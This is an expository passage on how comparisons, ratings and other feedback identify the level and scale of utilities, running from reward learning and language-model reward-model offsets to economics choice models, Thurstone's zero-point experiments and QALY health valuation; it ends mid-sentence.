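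A reward function can produce a good policy even if it is wrong about situations the policy never reaches. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) sets the harder goal of learning accurate rewards for every state and action, so that they can transfer to new environments.

Every trajectory in this setting has $H$ stages, and the rewards can differ from stage to stage. If two trajectories differ only in the state and action at one stage, then under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of preferring one to the other equal the difference between their rewards at that stage. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, each stage has $SA$ rewards, so $SA - 1$ independent comparisons per stage identify all the differences if the learner knows the exact answer probabilities. For a robot with 10 locations, 4 actions and 5 stages, the learner would need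 195 comparisons in total.

One constant remains free at each stage, because every trajectory contains exactly one reward from that stage. Drago and colleagues fix this constant by setting one reward per stage to zero, which can't affect the choice between trajectories of the same length. The rewards should therefore transfer to a hotel with a different layout if the robot still works for five stages. But if it can finish after two, its best plan may depend on the constants for the three stages it would skip.

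People's answers are noisy, so the learner must estimate the probabilities by repeating questions. The number of questions in Drago and colleagues' bound grows with the fourth power of $SA$. For the robot, $(SA)^4$ is 2.56 million, before the other factors are included. Drago and colleagues also assume that the learner can construct any trajectory for use in a question. Few designers could ask that many questions, so the result is mainly useful for showing what comparisons can identify.

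### Setting a payoff to zero in economics

Economists have a similar problem when they infer payoffs from decisions such as whether a firm enters or leaves a market. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a decision-maker repeatedly picks an action, taking future payoffs into account, and the economist observes how often each action occurs in each state. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) analyses which predictions these data can support.

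With $A$ actions and $X$ states, there are $AX$ payoffs but only $(A-1)X$ independent choice probabilities, so one payoff per state remains free. If $\pi_a$ lists the payoffs of action $a$ in every state and $J$ is a reference action, then

$$\pi_a = (I - \beta F_a)(I - \beta F_J)^{-1}\,\pi_J + b_a$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\beta$ is the discount factor, and $F_a$ and $F_J$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under each action. The economist can calculate $b_a$ from the data if $\beta$ and the distribution of the noise are known. In a one-step decision, $\beta = 0$ and the equation determines only the difference $\pi_a - \pi_J$. In a dynamic model, a wrong value for $\pi_J$ also distorts the other payoffs through its effect on the future.

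Economists often fill the gap by setting some payoffs to zero. For example, consider a company that can open a hotel, pay a fixed cost each year to run it, and sell the building when it closes. Staying out of the market is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.95. The three columns below are invented, but they predict identical choices for any level of operating profit:

| | True values | Fixed cost set to 0 | Sale value set to 0 |
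|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per year | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Cost of opening | 10 | 29 | 2.4 |
| Sale value on closing | 8 | 28 | 0 |
| A 10% cut in the cost of opening | 1 | 2.9 | 0.24 |

Now suppose a government wants to predict the effect of a subsidy that covers 10% of the cost of opening. With the true values, the company pays 9 to open, and selling a year later is worth $0.95 \times 8 = 7.6$ today, so it has no reason to open just to sell. With the values in the middle column, it pays 26.1 and the later sale is worth 26.6 today, so the model predicts that companies will open hotels just to sell them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues describe the same error in their own entry and exit example, where setting fixed costs to zero exaggerates the predicted effect of a proportional subsidy. Setting the sale value to zero can even make the predicted effect go in the wrong direction.

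A subsidy of 1 wouldn't cause this problem, because it has the same effect on choices in all three columns. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that we can reliably predict how both behaviour and welfare change when amounts specified in advance are added to payoffs. Predictions of behaviour also remain reliable when an option is removed, provided the effects of the remaining actions don't change. Predictions are generally unreliable for percentage changes that apply to only some payoffs. Adding the same amount to every payoff in every state doesn't affect anyone's incentives in their model, which has no final period.

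Kalouptsidi and colleagues also examine US farmers' decisions about whether to plant crops. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. They estimated those costs from land resale prices and rejected the assumption that they were zero. The model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns with either set of costs. But the two sets led to different predictions about the effect of a higher replanting cost, similar to a fertiliser tax, and some of those predictions went in opposite directions.

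## What happens when scores are compared across prompts?

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's responses. Developers use the scores to train chatbots, to pick the best of several responses and to filter data for later training. They usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask raters which response in each pair is better, and adjust the network to make this loss as small as possible:

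$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y^+) \,-\, r(x,\,y^-))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the response the rater chose, $y^-$ is the other response, and $r$ is the score. The fraction is the probability of the rater's choice under the Bradley–Terry model, with scores used as utilities.

A prompt offset is a constant $c(x)$ added to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the offset cancels in the difference between their scores. Training data with 10,000 prompts therefore leave 10,000 constants undetermined.

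### Four responses from a hotel chatbot

Suppose Ana's hotel wants to keep the better half of its chatbot's responses to train the next version. Guests have asked what time breakfast starts and how to spend a day in Lisbon, and the chatbot has written two responses to each prompt. The table shows the true helpfulness of each response, from 0 to 4, and the scores from three reward models that differ only in their offset for the Lisbon prompt.

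| Response | True helpfulness | Offset 0 | Offset 2.5 | Offset 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Breakfast B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lisbon A | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Lisbon B | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 6 |
| **Mean helpfulness of the top two** | | **3.5** | **3** | **1.5** |

The gap within each prompt is always 1, so the three reward models have the same loss and pick the same best response to each prompt. But they give the hotel different training data. An offset above 1 replaces Breakfast B with Lisbon A, and an offset above 3 replaces both breakfast responses. A fixed threshold has the same problem. If the hotel accepts every response that scores above 2.5, it accepts two responses with the first reward model and all four with the others.

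*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) sorts the common uses of reward models by whether an offset can affect them. An offset doesn't affect the choice of the best response to one prompt, or a comparison of two chatbots on identical prompts. It can affect which responses are in the top fraction of a pool and which pass a single threshold. Benchmarks such as RewardBench test only comparisons within a prompt, so all three of the hotel's reward models would get the same mark.

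### Training on average ratings

Poolwise is a protocol for testing reward models on the kind of filtering the hotel wants to do. It pools responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores, and measures the average quality of the kept responses using labels that the reward model didn't produce. It reports accuracy within prompts separately. The main tests keep 30% of the pool.

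To find out whether training can improve the offsets, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. A reward model can learn from such ratings by minimising the squared difference between its scores $r_j$ and the ratings $h_j$. If $e_j = r_j - h_j$ is the error on response $j$, the average loss over the $n$ responses to one prompt splits into two parts:

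$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

The bars denote averages for that prompt. The part with $e_j - \bar e$ measures errors in the gaps between responses, which an offset doesn't change. The part with $\bar r - \bar h$ measures the error in the average score. If the breakfast responses have ratings of 4 and 3 but scores of 9 and 8, the gap is correct and the entire loss of 25 comes from the average.

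The researchers trained otherwise matched networks under three conditions. One used the full loss with each prompt's correct average rating. Another shuffled the average ratings between prompts, so that the network still had a target for each average but usually the wrong one. The last left out the average term. They trained on 5,239 prompts with four responses each, repeated every condition with five random seeds, and tested on 1,123 other prompts. These are the results for networks with 1.7 billion parameters:

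| Training target for each prompt's average | Mean helpfulness of the kept 30% | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 0.753 |
| Shuffled | 3.234 | 0.747 |
| None | 3.226 | 0.761 |

Random selection would give 2.850, and sorting by the ratings themselves would give 3.808. Using correct averages instead of none improved the result by 0.118 points (interval 0.072 to 0.160), which made the gain over random selection about a third larger. The difference was positive for all five seeds, and networks with 0.6 billion parameters gave a similar difference of 0.095. Shuffled averages did much worse than correct ones, so the benefit came from having the right averages, not just from having a target.

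The network with no average term was the most accurate within prompts but selected the worst data. A developer choosing among the three with an ordinary benchmark would therefore have picked the wrong one for filtering.

None of these networks used the Bradley–Terry loss, since even the one with no average term learned from the sizes of rating gaps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested that loss in a separate experiment with 6,667 preference pairs. When they picked the best of four responses to each prompt, the Bradley–Terry network and the network with correct averages gave nearly the same quality, and the 0.016-point difference could easily be chance. When they selected across prompts, the difference was 0.180 points. Some of that difference may come from the extra detail in ratings, because the two networks differed in more than the average term.

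It is less clear that better filtering leads to better chatbots. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained language models on data selected in two ways and found no difference in the results.

### Subtracting the offset

A simple way to remove an offset is to generate some reference responses to each prompt, score them, and subtract their average from the score of every response. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski call this reference centring. They used twelve references per prompt, from two small language models, and tested six existing reward models on 378 HelpSteer prompts. Centring can't change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses in every case:

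| Reward model | Trained on | Raw scores | Centred scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Pairs | 3.274 | 2.941 | −0.333 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Pairs | 3.240 | 2.976 | −0.264 |
| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 3.203 | 3.055 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.331 | 3.203 | −0.128 |
| URM | Ratings | 3.280 | 3.130 | −0.150 |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.313 | 3.247 | −0.066 |

Random selection from this pool gives an average rating of 2.83, so Skywork V2 lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. Centring replaced half of the 454 responses Skywork V2 had selected. The new responses averaged 2.65 and the ones they replaced averaged 3.31, which accounts for the whole drop of 0.33.

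Informative offsets are unsurprising in the three models trained on ratings. The other three were trained on pairs, and the pairwise loss doesn't reward a correct offset. They still lost at least as much from centring as most of the models trained on ratings did.

In the hotel example, suppose the reference responses have an average helpfulness of 3.5 for the breakfast prompt and 1.5 for the Lisbon prompt. After centring, the better response to each prompt scores 0.5 and the worse one −0.5, whatever the offset was. The hotel therefore keeps the better response to each prompt, and their mean helpfulness is 3. Without centring, the mean would have been 1.5 if the offset was 5, and 3.5 if it was 0. Centring removes a bad offset, but also the real difference in average quality between the breakfast and Lisbon responses.

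The losses therefore show that a prompt's average score carried enough information about quality to be worth keeping, but they don't show that the six models had correct offsets. For the two Skywork models, a predictor that ignored differences between responses to the same prompt selected data with mean helpfulness of 3.05 and 3.15. Centred scores, which contain only those differences, selected data with a mean of about 2.94 for both.

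The size of the loss depended on which language models wrote the references, but centring usually made results worse on other tasks too. When responses had to follow precise instructions, centring lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points in all six models. It also lowered the quality of selected news summaries in five of the six models, although one of those five results could be due to chance.

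### Where could the information come from?

One plausible explanation is that a network uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose it learns from thousands of pairs that a response with a false claim usually loses to one without. The easiest way to fit those pairs is to lower the score of any response with a false claim. If both Lisbon responses recommend a museum that closed years ago, both get low scores, even though no training pair required this. The network could add any offset to all the scores for a prompt without increasing its loss, but training may tend to find solutions without unnecessary offsets.

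An experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gives some support to this. Across HelpSteer prompts, the models' average scores correlated at 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human ratings. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The useful information in the scores therefore seems to depend on how well a response fits its prompt. It isn't just polished writing, because the responses stayed the same.

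Another possibility is that the network detects prompts that tend to get poor responses. The researchers gave only the prompts to a language model not trained for scoring, and used its internal state to predict the reward models' average scores. The predictions explained 11% to 40% of the variation in those averages on held-out prompts. A network could therefore learn to give low scores to all responses to a hard prompt based on the prompt alone.

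The ratings may also have leaked into training. Skywork V2's developers drew their pairs from a larger collection that included HelpSteer, and they don't state how much of it they kept. Tulu 3 is better evidence because it learned from pairs and has no documented exposure to HelpSteer. It still lost 0.148 points.

The offsets also contain much that is unrelated to quality. Differences between prompts account for about 26% of the variation in HelpSteer's human ratings, but 45% to 65% of the variation in reward model scores. In HelpSteer2, a later data set, they account for almost none of the variation in human ratings, but 34% to 64% in the six models' scores. Most of the reward models tested also gave clearly lower scores to responses to longer prompts, relative to human ratings.

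This makes thresholds unreliable on new data. Thresholds set to keep 30% of responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better responses, because HelpSteer2 has responses from different language models.

### Scores from users' reactions

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) train a reward model without any pairs. They use a language model to classify how each user in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, reacted to the previous response. In a sample of 10,000 reactions, 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They then search for less explicit signs of approval and discard the unclear cases, leaving about 186,000 responses labeled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

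The network estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Adding an offset to all the scores for a prompt would change these probabilities and make them fit the labels worse, so the labels determine the offset. This doesn't require assuming that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

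Peng and colleagues tested the scores across prompts using 948 responses that had received positive or negative reactions. They measured how often a positive response outscored a negative one from anywhere in the set. WildReward did significantly better than the conventional reward models they compared it with, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from the same source and classification method as its training labels. On HelpSteer, where people other than the users gave the ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that WildReward selected responses with a mean helpfulness of 3.24, while the six models in the table ranged from 3.20 to 3.33.

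Users' satisfaction is also a questionable measure of quality. People often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, so the refusal is labeled a bad response. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 of these labels, out of 186,000 labels in total. This raised the smaller WildReward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on pairs where refusing was right, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on pairs where answering was right. Since so few corrections had such a large effect, the scores probably depend heavily on how the researchers interpret complaints.

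### Gains of unknown size

Developers sometimes have to weigh an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another. Suppose the hotel has two versions of its chatbot. Version A corrects a dangerous mistake about nuts in the breakfast, and version B improves the wording of the Lisbon itinerary. Raters prefer A's response to the breakfast prompt and B's response to the Lisbon prompt. If A's gain is worth 10 and B's is worth 1, the hotel should release A, but if the values are reversed, it should release B. Raters who answer without noise would give the same answers in both cases.

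Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove this formally in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They assume that a developer has consistent preferences between whole language models, and that the training data show only which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can select the developer's favourite model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The proof uses two models and two prompts, as in the hotel example. Two developers prefer the same response to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their data are identical, so any algorithm selects the same model for both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

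Prompt offsets don't cause this failure. Both versions of the chatbot have to answer the Lisbon prompt, so adding 5 to every Lisbon score raises both totals by 5. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all models in the same way exactly when

$$r_1(x, y) = a\, r_2(x, y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

The constant $b(x)$ can be different for every prompt, but the scale $a$ has to be the same for all of them.

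| Change to all the scores for one prompt | Best response to that prompt | Top 30% of a pool | Choice between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant | Stays the same | Can change | Stays the same |
| Multiply by a positive number | Stays the same | Can change | Can change |

The theorem depends on ignoring noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model with the same noise for every prompt, raters would choose A's response with probability 0.99995 if its gain were 10 and 0.73 if it were 1, so enough answers would show which version to release. Whitfill and Slocum don't trust this method. They point out that nearly everyone would reject dangerous medical advice, but nearly everyone would also pick a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one. Choice rates can therefore be similar even when the stakes are very different. Most data sets also contain only one comparison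 for each pair, although a network can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs.

Their alternative is to ask raters how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They collected more than 25,000 such amounts from five people. If a dollar is worth the same for every prompt, the amounts measure gains on a common scale, and unlimited accurate data would identify the best model. But each amount still measures only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so the offsets cancel as before. Willingness to pay would therefore help the hotel choose between chatbots, but not filter its four responses.

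In the most direct test, raters said which of two models they preferred when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the model the raters preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. The evidence from full training runs is weaker. The resulting chatbot won 5.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, up from 3.8%, and the paper gives no margin of error for either figure. No money changed hands, so the raters could name any amount at no cost.

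Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion from a different model. They treat a pretrained language model as a fixed collection of strategies for answering prompts, and further training as learning which strategy to use when. The language model can't tell every prompt apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them. This simplified version of their example has three prompts that look the same to it:

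| | Direct answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 1 | 0.9 |
| Another easy problem | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hard problem | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Total utility** | **2** | **2.7** |

The direct strategy wins two of the three comparisons, but the careful one is better overall. If each careful answer were worth only 0.1, the comparisons would have the same results, but the direct strategy would be better overall.

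Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen with any pretrained model and any training method, even with unlimited noise-free rankings. If there are $m$ strategies and far more prompts than the language model can distinguish, some set of utilities makes the result worse than the best achievable model by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{m}$. That factor depends on where zero utility is set. In the table it is $2.7/2 = 1.35$, but adding 10 to every utility reduces it to $32.7/32$, or about 1.02, without changing which strategy is best. The theorem excludes such shifts by assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 for each prompt.

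They also prove a bound of order $m$ for noisy answers, when the chance of choosing a response is proportional to its utility. Such answers reveal only the ratios between utilities, so each prompt has its own unknown scale. The result doesn't cover the usual Bradley–Terry model, in which noise reveals differences in utility. Zhao and colleagues accept this but doubt that noise is informative about reasoning tasks.

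Their evidence concerns backtracking, in which a language model stops to check and revise its work. For each of 50 problems, they generated two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and used another language model as the rater. It chose the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. This fits the example, since checking wastes time when the answer is already right. But the experiment left out problems where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one, so it can't show whether training on a full set of comparisons would discourage a useful habit.

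## Which other feedback supplies the level?

When Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay for a better response instead of a worse one, the amounts measured only the difference in utility between the two responses. If Ana says how much she would pay for a night at the Garden instead of no night, her answer also depends on the level. We can check whether a kind of feedback can fix the level by writing down how the answers depend on utility, adding a constant $a$ to every learned utility, and seeing whether the answers change.

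In the table, $F(x) = 1/(1+\exp(-x))$ is the logistic curve and $e$ is noise with a mean of zero. The third column gives the change in the quantity that determines the answer.

| Feedback | Observation equation | Effect of the shift | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of one option | $y = u_i + e$ | $+a$ | Level |
| Observed utility of a chosen option | $y = u_i + e$ | $+a$ | Level |
| Accept or reject | $P(\text{accept}) = F(u_i - t)$ | $+a$ | Level relative to the threshold $t$ |
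| "None of these" | $P(\text{none}) = e^{u_0}/(e^{u_0} + \sum_k e^{u_k})$ | $+a$ for each option against "none" | Level relative to taking nothing |
| Buying at price $p$ | $P(\text{buy}) = F(u_i - \lambda p)$ | $+a$ | Level relative to not buying |
| Two items or one | $P(\text{A and B}) = F(u_A + u_B - u_C)$ | $+a$ | Level, if utilities add up |
| Strength of preference | $y = u_A - u_B + e$ | Cancels | Gaps |
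| Which pair is easier to tell apart | $P(\text{AB}) = F(\lvert u_A - u_B\rvert - \lvert u_C - u_D\rvert)$ | Cancels | Relative sizes of gaps |
| Response time | $E[T] = h(\lvert u_A - u_B\rvert)$ | Cancels | Sizes of gaps, scale |

The weight-sum test works here too: the shift cancels only when the weights on the learned utilities add up to zero.

For prices, $\lambda$ is the utility of one unit of money. In his 1952 talk *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone also describes a purchase as the utility of the object plus the negative utility of its price. Suppose Ana would pay up to €80 for the Garden and up to €40 for the Station. If her comparisons show that the hotels' utilities differ by 1, then one unit of utility is worth €40, so the Garden's utility is 2 and the Station's is 1. An ordinary sale reveals less. If she books the Garden at €60, the booking shows only that it was probably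 worth at least €60 to her.

### Feedback about gaps

The site could ask Ana to move a slider between "much prefer the Station" and "much prefer the Garden". *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a thesis on teaching robots from human feedback, calls these scale questions. If the slider shows the utility gap with noise of standard deviation 1, a hundred answers estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1, compared with 0.23 for a hundred ordinary comparisons. But the slider doesn't supply the level, because the average answer is 1 whether the utilities are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11.

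*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing a person two pairs of robot trajectories and asking which pair is easier to tell apart. The person then gives a preference within that pair only. This should be less work than judging two nearly identical trajectories, and it reveals something about the strength of preference.

For example, a customer with utilities of 1, 2 and 4 for three hotels gives the same answers to noise-free comparisons as a customer with utilities of 1, 3.5 and 4. Their answers differ if they are asked whether the top two or the bottom two hotels are easier to tell apart. The first customer picks the top two, which differ by 2 rather than 1, and the second picks the bottom two, which differ by 2.5 rather than 0.5. But a customer with utilities of 11, 12 and 14 answers both kinds of question the same way as the first customer, so the answers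 don't determine the level of utility.

Response times also depend on the gap in the usual model of how people decide. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up at a rate proportional to the utility gap $g$ until it reaches a boundary, and the person then answers. If we set the boundary so that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the mean decision time is

$$\frac{2}{g}\tanh\!\left(\frac{g}{2}\right)$$

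measured in units of the time it takes to choose between two equally good hotels. A gap of 1 gives 0.92 and a gap of 3 gives 0.60.

Response times can help with the scale. A careless rater and a careful rater comparing two similar hotels both choose inconsistently, so choices alone can't separate them, but the careless rater answers quickly and the careful one slowly. If people also answered faster when both hotels were good, their response times would contain information about the level, but the site would have to know the size of that effect to use it.

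### How many answers fix the level?

Suppose comparisons have already determined the gaps. The site then knows every utility up to a constant, $u_i = g_i + a$, and each rating gives an estimate of that constant. If rating $j$ is for hotel $i_j$, the site can average the estimates from $n$ ratings:

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - g_{i_j}), \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

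If the rating noise has a standard deviation of 1, 100 independent ratings estimate the level of utility with a standard error of 0.1, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.2. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 10,000 ratings.

Ana can rate any of the hotels, because the known gaps between them make a rating of one informative about all. Rating 1,000 hotels separately, each to a standard error of 0.1, would take 100,000 ratings. With the gaps known from comparisons, 100 ratings are enough. This approach saves proportionally fewer ratings when there are many constants to estimate. The average ratings that improved filtering in Poolwise provide a level for each prompt, so 10,000 unrelated prompts would need a million ratings at the same precision, unless the network can generalise from one prompt to another.

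These calculations assume that ratings and comparisons use the same unit. If they don't, the site can also estimate the conversion rate between the two units, provided Ana rates hotels whose utilities differ enough.

Accept-or-reject answers can be even more efficient if they contain no noise. Suppose the site has ranked 1,024 hotels for Ana, and she accepts every hotel above some point. Each question about a hotel in the middle of the remaining range rules out about half of the possible thresholds, so about 10 questions locate the threshold (at most 11, because she might reject all 1,024). If the hotels are spread evenly over 10 units of utility, the site then knows the level relative to her threshold to within about 0.01 units.

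If Ana's answers are noisy and adjacent hotels are 0.01 apart, her answers near the threshold are close to coin flips, and a single wrong answer can send the search to the wrong part of the list. Under the logistic model, each accept-or-reject answer adds at most ¼ to the curvature of the log-likelihood, so the standard error after $n$ answers is at least $2/\sqrt n$. The site therefore needs about 400 answers for a standard error of 0.1. If it asks about hotels she accepts 95% of the time, it needs about 2,100.

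Logistic noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8. It would take about 330 ratings with that much noise to reach the same precision, so near the threshold, a yes-or-no answer is almost as useful as a numerical rating.

### A generous rater

A person who gives high scores to everything has a personal bias, $b_r$, which adds to every rating:

$$y_{ri} = u_i + b_r + e_{ri}$$

If we add $a$ to every utility and subtract it from the bias, the ratings stay the same, so the constant is free again. Ana might rate the Garden 8 out of 10 because she loves it or because she never gives less than 7. Her 100 ratings fix the sum of the level and her bias to within about 0.1, but they can't separate the two. This is partly why Thurstone preferred comparisons. He noted that people vary tremendously in how they use superlatives.

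Asking more people can help when they are all judging the same quantity, such as the accuracy of a chatbot's response. If $R$ raters give $m$ ratings each and their biases have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\tau$, the standard error of the level is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{R} + \frac{s^2}{Rm}}$$

With $\tau = s = 1$, 100 ratings from one person have a standard error of about 1. Ten ratings from each of ten people reduce it to 0.33, and one rating from each of 100 people reduces it to 0.14. But if everyone is generous by half a point, the average will be half a point too high however many people rate.

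Other people's ratings can't determine Ana's own enjoyment, but the site could ask her to rate a night at home on the same scale as her hotel stays. Subtracting her home ratings from her hotel ratings cancels her bias and leaves the level relative to a night at home. With a hundred ratings of each, the difference would have a standard error of 0.14.

As with any outside option, this level is relative only to that option, here a night at home. If Ana also accepts or rejects hotels for a trip her employer pays for, those answers have a different zero. The site can't put both kinds of answer on one scale until it learns how the zeros are related.

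### Comparisons plus a few labels

Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Regression with Comparisons*, study how many direct measurements, or labels, a learner needs when comparisons are plentiful. The learner estimates a function that predicts an item's value from $d$ features, using a ranking of $n$ items and noisy labels for $m$ of them. The ranking gives only the order of the values, so the labels have to supply the rest.

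Suppose Ana ranks eight hotels from worst to best and rates the second, fifth and seventh as 3, 2.6 and 5. The ratings of 3 and 2.6 contradict her ranking. The Ranking-Regression algorithm would correct them with isotonic regression, which changes the ratings as little as possible to fit the ranking, so both become 2.8. Each unrated hotel then takes the value of the nearest rated hotel below it, so hotels two to six get 2.8 and hotels seven and eight get 5. The worst hotel has no rated hotel below it, so it gets a default value of 0, which isn't based on any rating. A new hotel takes the value of the most similar hotel on the list.

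For functions that change at a limited rate, the mean squared error with labels alone shrinks as $m^{-2/(d+2)}$. With a perfect ranking, it is at most of order

$$m^{-2/3} + n^{-2/d}$$

ignoring logarithms. With ten features, reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as many labels without a ranking but only about 32 times as many with one. The ranking itself must contain 100,000 times as many items, so the method is useful only if comparisons are much cheaper than labels.

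Mistakes in the ranking can remove its benefit. If a fraction $\nu$ of pairs is in the wrong order, the error bound gains a term of order $\sqrt\nu$ that doesn't shrink with more labels. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest fitting the function with and without the ranking, then keeping whichever version better predicts held-out labels.

When the function is a weighted sum of $d$ features, comparisons reveal the relative weights, so labels are needed only to find their overall size. With $m$ labels, the squared error is then of order $1/m$ plus a term that falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, whereas labels alone give an error of order $d/m$. With 50 features, plentiful comparisons reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly 50.

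Like the model of Ana's weights, this one has no constant term, so the labels supply the scale but the level is assumed. If we added an unknown constant, the average label would estimate it with an error of $s/\sqrt m$. A small set of labels could therefore supply both the scale and the level.

Xu and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the prices of Airbnb listings and to compare listings with each other. Combining the estimates and comparisons gave significantly more accurate predictions than ordinary regression for the same amount of workers' time. Xu and colleagues also cite two 2017 papers that use binary search for classification, where the learner only has to decide which items are above a threshold. The learner can do that with the ranking and the threshold, without knowing the sizes of the gaps between items.

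### Finding zero with birthday presents

Some choices can supply the level without the person giving a number. In his 1952 talk, Thurstone described an ongoing experiment in which several hundred people were asked to choose between birthday presents. Some questions offered one present or another, and others offered two presents together or a third alone.

Suppose choices between single presents put B 1 unit above A and C 3 units above A. If A is worth $a$, the presents are worth $a$, $a+1$ and $a+3$. If people choose A and B together over C half the time, then

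$$a + (a+1) = a+3$$

so $a = 2$ and the presents are worth 2, 3 and 5. The constant counts twice on one side and once on the other, so it doesn't cancel. Zero is the value of receiving nothing. Thurstone and Jones published the method in 1957 as *The Rational Origin for Measuring Subjective Values*, where a rational origin means a zero point with a real meaning.

The method assumes that two presents together are worth the sum of their separate values. If A and B are both cookbooks, the pair might be worth 1 unit less than the sum. The equation would then be $a + (a+1) - 1 = a + 3$, so the true value of $a$ would be 3, and the simple calculation would underestimate the value of every present by 1 unit. Thurstone expected such effects to be negligible with only four or five objects.

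*A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons* (Shuford, Jones and Bock, 1960) checked the result with lotteries. A person who values B at 3 and C at 5 should be indifferent between B for certain and a 60% chance of C with a 40% chance of nothing. If both presents were worth 1 unit more, the chance of C would have to be 4/6, or about 67%. The lottery method doesn't assume that the utilities of presents add, but it does assume that people weight utilities by their probabilities. For four presents from the earlier experiment, the two methods gave the same zero and unit. This agreement is good evidence because the methods could have failed for different reasons, although four birthday presents are a rather easy case.

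### Measuring health against years of life

Health economists need the level because they compare treatments that improve life with treatments that extend it. They measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply time by the value of a person's health. *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L* describes the scale, on which full health is 1, dead is 0, and states worse than dead are negative.

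For example, a treatment that raises a patient's health from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years gains 2 QALYs, and one that adds four years of life at 0.46 gains 1.84. If every state short of full health were worth 0.1 more, the first treatment would still gain 2 QALYs, but the second would gain 2.24 and rank higher.

The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire describes health on five dimensions, each with five levels of severity, for a total of 3,125 states. Researchers can ask members of the public to choose between two states, which *Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments* describes as relatively easy to understand. But the answers don't show where dead belongs. Let $D_s$ be the distance from full health down to state $s$, in units of choice noise, and let $K$ be the distance from full health down to dead. The value of the state is

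$$1 - \frac{D_s}{K}$$

Choices between living states identify $D_s$ but not $K$. A state 3 units below full health ($D_s = 3$) is worth 0.5 if dead is 6 units below full health ($K = 6$), but −0.5 if dead is only 2 units below ($K = 2$). Because the QALY scale fixes full health at 1 and dead at 0, the missing level appears here as an unknown scale factor.

Time trade-off answers supply the level of utility. An interviewer might offer ten years in a certain health state or a shorter time in full health, and adjust the shorter time until the person is indifferent. If the person is indifferent at five years, the state has a value of $5/10 = 0.5$. For a state worse than dead, the interviewer adds a period of full health at the start. If ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state are as good as four healthy years alone, then $10 + 10u = 4$ and $u = -0.6$. Because the two lives have different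 lengths, adding a constant to the value of every year lived would add more to the longer life and so change the answers.

In *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway*, Garratt, Stavem and colleagues (2024) combined both kinds of answer. They interviewed 1,321 adults between November 2019 and December 2022, with a long break for the pandemic, and kept 1,237 for the analysis. The interviews covered 86 states directly. Each person valued 10 states by time trade-off and made 7 choices between pairs of states, which gave 12,370 valuations and 8,659 choices in total.

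If $d_s$ is the loss of value in state $s$, we can write their hybrid model as

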